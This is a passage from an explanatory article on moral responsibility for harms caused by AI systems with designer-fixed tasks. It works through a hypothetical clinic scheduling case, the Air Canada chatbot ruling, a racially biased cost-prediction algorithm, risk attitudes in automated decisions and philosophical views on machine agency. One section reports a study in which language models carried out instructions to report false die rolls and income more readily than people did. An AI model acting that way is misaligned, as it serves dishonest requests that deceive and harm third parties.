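# Moral responsibility for AI systems that carry out tasks fixed by their designers

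## What it means to be responsible for what a machine does

Moral responsibility for AI systems, a subject in applied ethics and the philosophy of technology, concerns who deserves blame when an AI system harms someone and what the people behind the system owe the person harmed. Many AI systems carry out a fixed task, meaning a goal, rule or target that people set before use and that the system does not revise. Such a system can do harm without malfunctioning, because the harm comes from the task or from how an organisation uses the system.

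In a hypothetical case, a chain of outpatient clinics loses money when patients miss appointments, so it buys software that estimates from past bookings how likely each patient is to miss one. The managers have the software double-book any slot where the estimate exceeds 40 per cent. If both patients arrive, staff see the one with the lower estimate and rebook the other. A bus driver whose shifts change every week has missed three appointments in two years. She finds a lump in her breast and books an examination, and the software estimates a 45 per cent chance that she will miss it. She and the other patient booked for that slot both arrive. The receptionist follows the instruction on the screen and offers the bus driver the next free date, seven weeks later. By then the cancer has spread. An engineer who checks the software finds no fault in it, because about 45 of every hundred patients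 with her score do miss their appointments.

"It only did what it was told" is true of this software, and people can say it either to assign blame or to avoid it. The bus driver can mean it as an accusation against whoever decided to count missed appointments without asking why patients miss them, and whoever settled on 40 per cent. The clinic's staff can offer it as an excuse, since the software ranked the patients as its makers built it to and the staff merely followed the ranking. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this habit of using the computer as a scapegoat in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), she counted it among four barriers to accountability. The others were the problem of many hands (the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed), the acceptance of bugs as inevitable,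 and companies' practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

A bolder excuse is that the machine acted by itself. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the case in its analysis of a bill to rule out such arguments. The legislative staff who wrote it knew of no defendant who had won with one. The bill became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants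 who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others, so a clinic and its software supplier could still blame each other.

### Five senses of the word

People can agree on every fact about the bus driver and still disagree about responsibility, because they mean different things by the word. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six concepts the word can refer to and uses them to identify where disputes commonly start. Five senses are enough for judging harm done through a machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, illustrates three of them using one laboratory as an example.

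Someone is causally responsible for a harm if they played a part in the chain of events that led to it. Suppose a scientist is carrying a tube of toxin when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would want to punish her. Machines can also be causes in this sense. Without the double-booking, a doctor would have examined the bus driver that morning.

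Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a wrong. Suppose the same scientist belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. She then deserves condemnation and punishment, whether or not she receives either.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The scientist has to check her tubes for cracks and make sure the room seals properly, and she has these duties even when nothing breaks.

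Answerability means owing the people affected an explanation and a justification. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), who call it accountability in *Responsibility beyond control*, give the example of someone who suddenly slaps the other person in a conversation. The person slapped may ask why and deserves a reply, even if the reply is that a seizure moved the arm. The seizure removes the blame, but reasonable suspicion that the other person was in control is enough to justify asking. By the same reasoning, the clinic owes the bus driver an account of what happened before anyone has established that somebody there did wrong.

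Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and it can exist without blame. For example, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, to software developers and AI providers for products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026 (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The damage must still come from a defect in the product, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *New product liability risks for AI products*. In Europe, the bus driver's lawyer would have to argue that the software was defective even though it met its specification.

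A person can be responsible in some of these senses and not in others. The receptionist helped cause the delay and had duties at the desk, yet may deserve no blame. The chain of clinics may owe an explanation and compensation even if no single manager is to blame. So the fact that nobody is to blame does not mean that nobody owes her anything, although people under pressure often conclude that it does.

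### Looking back and looking forward

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "What is a person responsible for?" can be a question about fault or about duties. Backward-looking responsibility, which includes blameworthiness, answerability and liability, concerns something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to ensure that something does or does not happen, and one has to judge it from a standpoint at which the outcome is still open.

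Van de Poel and Sand take their account of this obligation from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Someone who must see to an outcome has to be satisfied that a process that will produce it is under way, check from time to time that the process still works, and step in when it no longer seems likely to succeed. A person can do all this and still not get the outcome, and a good outcome that came about by luck does not show that anyone saw to it.

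The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn applied the distinction to a case that closely resembles the clinic's. A programmer was assigned to write code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole to whatever height a technician set, and the code did so. A technician then set the device to tabletop height without realising that a patient was still underneath, and the device crushed the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gotterbarn complained that computing professionals think of responsibility on the model of malpractice, waiting for an accident and then looking for reasons why it was not their fault. He wanted them to accept a positive responsibility to consider who might be under the device while they were writing the program.

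This forward-looking duty is unusually important for fixed tasks, because people who design an automated decision system settle in advance how it will treat each case and rarely see the individuals it affects. The important choices had been made months before the bus driver reached the desk. Whether the managers deserve blame will largely depend on what they checked before they switched the software on.

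### When blame is fair

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, though philosophers dispute each of them. The person's conduct must have helped cause the outcome. The person must have known, or been able to know, what might follow. And the person must have acted freely, without outside forces dictating the act. Philosophers usually call the first and third conditions together the control condition, and the second the knowledge condition.

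Group action raises a problem for even the safest-looking condition of responsibility, that a person causally contributed to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Christopher Kutz's example of the Allied bombing of Dresden. The raid used far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly claim that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz concluded that individual accountability should rest on the pilots' shared intention to take part. Others defend the causal requirement and argue that a person can contribute to an outcome that would have occurred anyway. An engineer who worked on one component of a large system is in a position much like that of one of the pilots.

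Freedom to act otherwise is the most contested condition for responsibility, largely because of an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform an action and can interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones decides on his own to perform it, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black can know what Jones will do. If some earlier sign guarantees the choice, the example presupposes that prior causes determine it, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not accept that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones may have had an alternative after all.

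Van de Poel and Sand follow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in holding that a person can be to blame without having had a real alternative. On their view, blame requires guidance control, which means that the action comes from the person's own decision-making and that this decision-making is of a kind that responds to reasons. Suppose the clinic's software would have cancelled the bus driver's slot within a minute whatever the receptionist did. A receptionist who protests in vain has a good excuse, and a much better one than a receptionist who gladly sends the driver away, thinking that unreliable patients deserve to wait, though neither could have saved the slot.

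Philosophers also disagree about when a person must have control to be blamed. Some hold that blame requires control over events already in motion. They conclude that self-directed machines open a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* responds with the example of a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the collision, but he had knowingly accepted the risk. The example is persuasive, but it would fail for a driver having the first seizure of his life, which suggests that blame in this case depends mostly on knowledge of the risk.

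Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to deserve blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a strict view, defended by Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy, that people deserve blame only for acts they consciously believed were wrong when they did them, or for ignorance that resulted from such acts. Its defenders accept that much everyday blame would then be unjustified. Their opponents say it is enough that the person was capable of noticing that the act was wrong. Ordinary practice fits the opponents' view. A driver who runs a red light cannot plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers ought to know it. California's general negligence law likewise makes people responsible for injuries that result from a "want of ordinary care or skill".

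Suppose the clinic's managers never asked which patients their rule would harm. On the strict view, they are blameworthy only if one of them thought that somebody ought to check and knowingly let it go. On the more demanding "should have known" view, they are blameworthy if competent managers would have asked. Under the strict view, organisations seem to benefit from not asking, which is uncomfortable, but its defenders can reply that this is a reason to impose duties to check, not proof that the ignorant deserve blame. The "should have known" standard is more useful for practical judgments about organisations because it focuses on what they could have found out and how much effort or money that would have taken.

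Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone ever deserves blame. Galen Strawson argues that people choose as they do because of the way they are, and that nobody creates himself. If he is right, neither the software engineer nor the clinic manager deserves blame, so his argument cannot help anyone decide between them. Derk Pereboom, who also rejects deserved blame, would still hold people responsible in ways that protect future victims or repair relationships.

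### The people involved

The developer is the organisation that builds the system and makes it available, here the software company. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people or in its own work, here the chain of clinics. The operator is the individual who works with the system's output, here the receptionist and in other cases a police officer or caseworker. The affected person is the one the system produces a result about. She usually has no contract with the developer and no say in the task. One organisation can fill two roles, as when a police force builds its own software.

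Legislators have begun to divide duties along these lines. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, was pending when the state's Senate Judiciary Committee described it in June 2025. It would require developers to evaluate their systems and give the results to deployers. Deployers would have to inform anyone subject to an important decision and offer them a chance to correct errors and appeal.

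A "designer" is anyone, in the organisation that builds the system or the one that uses it, who sets part of the system's task. An engineer at the software company who chose missed appointments as the thing to predict is a designer. So is the clinic manager who set the threshold, the score at which the system acts, at 40 per cent, even if that manager has never written code.

### How fixed is a fixed task?

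Systems differ in how much people settle beforehand, and three grades are worth separating.

In a fully specified system, people set both the goal and the means. One example is the alcohol lock fitted to cars in some countries, which keeps the car from starting unless the driver passes a breath test. Gotterbarn's X-ray program is another.

In a goal-specified system, people set the goal and the system works out how to reach it, usually by finding patterns in data. The clinic's software, for example, was given old bookings and the goal of predicting absences. Nobody programmed it to count changing shifts or past absences against a patient. The means can surprise the people who set the goal. If developers train a system to tell wolves from huskies but show it wolves only in snow and huskies only in towns, it may learn to detect snow instead. California's legal definition of AI fits this grade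 well because it describes a system that infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate its outputs.

A self-directed system would set its own goal, or replace the one people gave it, and would also choose how to pursue it.

The term "fixed task" covers fully specified and goal-specified systems. It stops applying when a system directs itself, because the reply "somebody told it to" then starts to become less convincing. The boundary is not always sharp. A system given a broad instruction, such as "reduce missed appointments", may adopt intermediate aims that its designers never considered. The further those aims are from the original instruction, the less that instruction explains the system's behavior.

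The word "autonomous" can obscure where a system stands on this scale. Engineers call a system autonomous when it performs complex tasks for long periods without human intervention, whereas in moral philosophy autonomy means acting on one's own thoughts and motives. A drone that patrols for a day without a pilot is autonomous in the engineers' sense, even if its designers fixed every detail of its task.

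A case like the bus driver's is best judged in a set order. The first step is to establish what people fixed before use and who fixed it, since nobody can assess a decision without knowing whose it was. The second is to ask whether the system itself could bear any of the responsibility. The third is to judge the task, because no amount of care in building or using a system can make an impermissible task acceptable. The fourth is to examine what the developer could control and foresee, what the deployer decided, and how much discretion the operator had. The last is to divide the responsibility among these people and work out what each now owes the woman who waited seven weeks.

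## Finding out what was fixed at design time, and by whom

Before the bus driver booked, several people had chosen what the software should predict, set the figure of 40 per cent and made other decisions that together determined her seven-week wait. Nobody at the chain of clinics decided that a woman with a lump in her breast should wait that long.

A fixed task usually has six layers. The table lists who tends to set each one, where to look for it and what people tend to leave undecided. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, data and performance. The objective function is the formula whose value the system is designed to maximize.

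| Layer | Who usually sets it | Where to look | What people often leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The deployer's managers | Business case, tender, contract | Which aim wins when two conflict |
| Target or proxy | The developer | Technical documentation, model card | Whether the proxy tracks the purpose equally well for everyone |
| Training data | The developer, using records that others kept | Model card, data documentation | Whom the records miss or misdescribe |
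| Threshold | The deployer, often starting from the developer's default | Settings, operating procedure | How many misses are worth one false alarm |
| Attitude to risk | The developer, often without discussing it | The objective function, if anywhere | Whose attitude it should be |
| Permitted conditions of use | The developer in the manual, the deployer in staff instructions | Manual, contract, staff protocol | What staff should do with cases outside the conditions |

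Asking who could have changed the layer is a more reliable way to find who is responsible for it than checking the name on a document. If the software arrived with a threshold of 40 per cent and the clinic's managers could have changed it on a settings page, they share responsibility for the figure with the engineer who chose the default.

The stated purpose often contains two aims, and the payment terms may show which one the organisation rewards. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), part of the companies' pay comes from the savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed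 them. These facts do not prove that the payment terms caused the denials, but they give an assessor reason to read the contract as well as the official description.

The target is the quantity the system predicts, usually a measurable proxy for what the designers care about. The clinic's managers cared about wasted slots, but the software predicted whether a patient would miss an appointment, whatever the reason. A welfare agency also chooses a proxy when it averages a claimant's income over a year to estimate what they earned in each fortnight.

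Developers choose the training data but seldom produce it. The clinic's old bookings showed that the bus driver had missed three appointments, but not that her employer changed her shifts every week.

The threshold can matter as much as the model. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the software would not have double-booked the bus driver's slot, because her estimate was 45 per cent, but more slots would have stood empty. Choosing the score at which a police camera flags a face involves the same kind of trade-off, and nobody can determine the right threshold from the data alone.

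Conditions of use determine where responsibility starts to shift from the developer to the deployer. Suppose the supplier's manual had restricted the software to routine check-ups. A manager who then used it for a suspected cancer would have set a new task that the supplier had excluded. If the manual did not mention suspected cancers, both organisations left open whether the software should be used for them.

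### An algorithm that predicted cost

A well-documented case of a harmful proxy comes from American hospitals. Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems rely on commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these products at a large academic hospital. The researchers had access to the algorithm's input data and scores, the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, and the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get such access.

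The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, using data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. Its makers had left out race. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

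Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores.

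The researchers then simulated a version without this gap. They repeatedly swapped white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

This happened because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average, because they received less care. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors.

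One way to tell a faulty system from a faulty task is to ask whether the harm would remain if the system performed its task perfectly. Here it would, because a perfect predictor of cost would still have ranked a sick patient who got little care below a healthier patient who got plenty. An engineer looking for bugs would have found none. Calibration, a common statistical check that compares how people from different groups with the same score turn out on the target, would have missed the problem too. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a system can pass this check while preserving a bias already in the target.

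Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the target. They trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, varying only the target, and ran the models on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
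|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It affected the models' performance much less, because the model trained on illness still found many of the expensive patients. Doctors had the final say for most patients but corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients had been selected at random at the same scores. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent.

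The developer had reasons for predicting cost. Insurers record costs carefully, the programmes exist partly to save money, and the rest of the industry predicted cost too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But this algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and the harm arose from a mismatch between the first two layers, purpose and target. If a hospital had wanted only to cut spending, it could have called the target correct, and a critic would have had to attack the purpose instead. A hospital that accepted the score as a measure of need contributed to the harm, as did the developer.

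### What has happened since 2019

These figures describe software from the 2010s. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, its staff repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build similar improvements into a later version of the product.

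The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* has since forbidden the health-care organisations it covers to discriminate through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, though the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear at the time. After a court struck down the wider rule's provisions on gender identity, the US health department, HHS, announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination.

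The duty to look at inputs is poorly suited to the 2019 case. The cost algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to put it on the list. But a hospital that searched the inputs for race would not have found race among them, because the racial disparity came from the target. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool if somebody compared its scores with patients' health, as the researchers did.

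Disclosure requirements are about to weaken. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and funded it, its intended use and population, its training data, its known risks and how its makers validated it. In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) issued *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule that cuts back the certification programme. The disclosure requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

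The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the medical-device regulator and the discrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and some replied that the real readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee such tools. That reply is convincing, because if a purchasing committee had read that a tool was meant to find the sickest patients but was trained on what patients cost, it might well have asked the question that outside researchers asked years later. From the end of December, a hospital will have this information only if it demands it in the contract. An assessor can still ask to see the old description of certified software that was in use between January 2025 and that date.

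### Whose attitude to risk?

Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a system that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose it. Many people would choose the first, and it is hard to call them irrational or immoral.

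Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses this example to present what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial system that cannot bear responsibility makes decisions on behalf of a person, and it is often unclear which person. (A "proxy" here stands in for a person, not for a quantity as in the technical sense.) The system could act for the individual user or for the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the rescue coordinator on duty. It could also act for someone who controls many such decisions at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

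These people see the gamble differently because they face it a different number of times. A coordinator may face such a choice once in her career, and if she gambles, she has an even chance of saving nobody. Over ten emergencies, always gambling has about a 17 per cent chance of saving fewer people than always taking the certain rescue. Over a hundred, always gambling saves 150 people on average against a certain 100, and Thoma puts the chance that it does worse at under 0.5 per cent. A designer who sets the policy for all hundred and insists on the safe option will almost certainly let more people die than one who chooses the gamble.

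The same conflict arises when a system imposes a risk. A self-driving car may have to choose between a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would accept the larger risk to one person to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, the drivers' choice would kill about 300 people and the other choice about 200.

Thoma observes that designers usually build systems to maximise the expected value of the objective function, which makes the systems risk neutral. Designers thus adopt the perspective of the person who oversees many decisions, often without realising that they have made a choice. Her argument for risk neutrality depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the number of decisions is large enough. If the chance of saving three people falls to 34 per cent, the gamble is still better on average,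 by a fiftieth of a life. But over a hundred emergencies, the policy of gambling would do worse than the safe policy nearly half the time, and reducing that chance to below 5 per cent would take more than ten thousand emergencies.

The other assumption is that the outcomes are independent, so that good luck in one place offsets bad luck in another. But copies of one system may share a mistake. If the 50 per cent estimate is too high for a certain kind of accident, it is too high every time a copy faces that kind, and the errors add up.

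Averages also hide who bears the risk. If one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either, expected value gives no reason to toss a coin rather than always choose the same person, although the coin seems fairer. Thoma sets this problem aside to concentrate on risk aversion, but it matters in the clinic. When two patients turn up for one slot, the software sends away the one with the higher estimated chance of missing an appointment. A patient with a poor attendance record is therefore nearly always the one sent away, even if the average outcome across all patients is good.

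One answer to the moral proxy problem is to let users choose their own attitude to risk, within limits. This respects reasonable disagreement, but Thoma thinks the aggregate result may be almost certainly worse. The alternative is to let designers or regulators decide for everyone. They do face the combined choice, but users will then have to live with decisions they would have refused to make. Thoma thinks both options involve a real sacrifice.

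She draws a conclusion about blame. Anyone who will have to answer for a decision has some claim to have it framed from their own point of view, and a single system cannot satisfy both the designer's claim and the user's. This is a reason to doubt that everybody shares responsibility for everything the system does. Suppose a hospital installs an alarm that its makers tuned for the best average result, and a nurse follows it on a night when it stays silent and a patient dies. The hospital cannot fairly blame her for that gamble, because somebody else took it when they set up the alarm. The hospital can still ask whether she neglected signs that she could see.

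### Setting a goal and leaving the means open

Designers also decide how much to spell out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) investigated what people do when they can get a machine to cheat for them without telling it how. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and, for each roll, earned as many US cents as the number reported, so they could earn more if the reported number was higher than the one rolled.

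The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. In the first, people reported the rolls themselves. In the second, they wrote explicit rules that told a machine which number to report for each possible roll. In the third, they chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine: one honest, one that always reported a six, and one in between. In the fourth, they set the machine's goal by turning a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

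| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal | about 15% |

In a further experiment with 801 people, one group reported the rolls themselves and everyone else could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, whichever way of instructing the machine they had, and they were about as honest as people in the corresponding conditions of the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat with each way of instructing the machine. It is hard to write "if the die shows a two, report a six" without seeing that this is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine.

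The researchers counted only one of the seven dial positions as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have scored about 14 per cent. The figure of 15 per cent therefore does not show that the other 85 per cent of participants set out to cheat. The general pattern is more reliable, because it held when the labels on the dial were changed and when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The researchers also asked other people how a machine trained on each of the example datasets would behave. The most common answer was correct for each dataset, which makes confusion a less likely explanation for the choice of dishonest data.

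Delegating to machines also weakened a safeguard, because they were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. When participants gave written instructions in the die game, they asked for dishonesty about a quarter of the time, with no clear difference between human and machine recipients. But across that game and another about declaring income for tax, human recipients carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. A receptionist told to send a woman with a lump home for seven weeks might have objected, but the clinic's software would send her home unless somebody had built in an exception.

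*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour when people delegate in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss, so delegation does not always make people behave worse. Incentives probably matter, since people in the die game could gain only by lying.

The participants are easy to hold responsible because no honest method could raise the profit above what the die had shown. Anyone who knowingly turned the dial to "maximize profit" had therefore asked for false reports. Responsibility is less clear for most designers. A system told to reduce missed appointments could send reminders, offer evening slots or steer unreliable patients elsewhere. Managers who never thought of steering patients elsewhere have not asked for it in the way the participants asked for lies. The cost algorithm is also an imperfect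 match for the experiment, because nothing in the 2019 study suggests that the algorithm's makers chose a vague target to avoid knowing how it would be met.

Designers are responsible for more than the methods they specify. If they weren't, they would have a reason to specify as little as possible. Leaving the method open is also a choice, usually made because it saves effort or improves the results. Designers cannot list every bad method, and people train systems on data because they cannot write all the rules. But designers can rule out the bad methods that a competent person in the field would think of. Anyone who has worked in a clinic knows that some appointments must not wait, and an exception for suspected cancer would have taken one line in the booking rules.

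Köbis and colleagues advise against ways of instructing machines that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. The same caution applies when an assessor reconstructs a task afterwards. If one of the six layers is blank, it is useful to record who could have filled it and who gained from leaving it blank.

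## Whether the system itself can bear any responsibility

The clinic's software helped cause the bus driver's wait, and legislators could make it legally liable, since they already impose legal duties on companies. It is harder to say whether the software could deserve blame or owe her an explanation.

Even if the software deserved some blame, the managers would not automatically deserve less. When two burglars rob a house together, both are to blame, and neither is less guilty because the other took part.

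### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) distinguish being a moral agent from being responsible, though people usually treat the two as one.

1. An agent is anything interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It changes state in response to a stimulus, can change state without one, and can change the rules by which its state changes.
2. A moral agent is an agent whose actions can be good or evil.
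3. Some software fits both descriptions.
4. Some software is therefore a moral agent, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility.

Such an agent is accountable only in the sense that it is the source of the good or evil. It need not owe anybody an explanation. Floridi and Sanders propose judging it by a threshold on whatever an observer can measure. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For software that controls a ventilator, the threshold might be a safe range of oxygen levels.

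Whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. Suppose the bus driver misses another appointment and the software's estimate for her rises. The software might look adaptable to a receptionist, who could think it has revised its rules, but not to an engineer, who would see the same formula with a new number in it.

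This approach lets people condemn and remove a harmful program without first settling whether it has a mind. Floridi and Sanders accept that it also makes the class of moral agents much larger. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi complains that people dismiss counterintuitive claims in ethics while accepting that the earth spins at more than a thousand miles an hour. The complaint is fair, but critics don't rely only on intuition. *Moral zombies* endorses the philosopher Gary Watson's view that moral agents govern themselves and are answerable to others. If Watson is right, a program that cannot answer to anyone is not a moral agent, even if it is dangerous.

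On Floridi and Sanders's account, a system with a fixed task bears no responsibility. From the engineer's view, software whose rules never change is not adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Even if we adopt the receptionist's view, in which the software is a moral agent, it still bears no responsibility.

### Moral entities, according to Johnson

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, agrees that computers belong in the moral world but denies that they are moral agents. She lists five conditions that philosophers commonly set for an action: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the mental states cause that behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help. Johnson grants that computers meet the last four, allowing that their internal states can cause their behaviour. The booking software's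 calculation, for example, changed the screen, and the change led to a sick woman being sent home. But she argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if they had some, they would lack an intention to act that arises from freedom.

Johnson gives the example of John and Jack, who each have a gun within reach and have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John forms the intention to shoot and does so, but Jack does not. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom. Some computer programs are unpredictable too, but she argues that nobody can know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

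That reply is too weak to support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because if nobody can know that the two are alike, nobody can know that they are different either. She also concedes that the freedom she means is "somewhat mysterious". Philosophers who require only guidance control, which involves responding to reasons, would not need this freedom. The gap in her argument makes no difference to the clinic's software, which lacks guidance control too.

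Johnson's positive account is more convincing. She argues that artefacts have a kind of intentionality because designers set them up to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. Whenever a person acts with an artefact, the action involves the designer's intentions, the user's intentions and the artefact's own intentionality. She illustrates this with a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

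She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. It improves its methods until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Her verdict does not change, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". The designer's and the user's ignorance means only that they took a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Matthias had argued two years earlier that the less control people have over such machines, the less reasonable it is to hold those people responsible.

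On Johnson's view, a fixed task is a product of somebody's intentions. People can therefore call the clinic's double-booking rule unjust without blaming the software, and then ask who set the rule.

### Who can rewrite the table?

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

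They first distinguish the user, who sees how the agent behaves, from the designer, who also sees what controls it. They then picture the controls as a table that lists what the agent does next for every combination of state and input.

In the simplest case, the agent cannot modify its table. A user may still think it learns and chooses, since a large enough table can contain different responses to different histories, but the designer can see that all the responses were there from the start. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that this agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

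In the next case, the agent can modify only part of its table. The clinic's software would fit this case if it adjusted the weight of past absences every month but could not change its goal. The designer would have chosen what could change and how, but not each new weight.

In the last case the agent can modify the whole table. Grodzinsky and colleagues suppose that it also has "learning*" and "intentionality*", where the asterisks mark technical versions of the human capacities, and that it meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Even then, they argue, the designer retains strong moral responsibility. That responsibility might be less than full, since the agent wrote the later entries. But the designer built and released an agent that could rewrite itself, and a person who opens a tiger's cage is responsible for the bite even though they did not choose the victim.

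Modern AI systems rarely look up their outputs in a table. A neural network calculates them from many numbers, called weights, that are set during training. But once the developer freezes the weights at release, the network works like an unmodifiable table. It gives the same output for the same input, and in principle somebody could write down every pair. If the system picks its outputs partly at random, the table's entries are probabilities, which don't change either. So the verdict of full responsibility seems to apply here too, with two complications.

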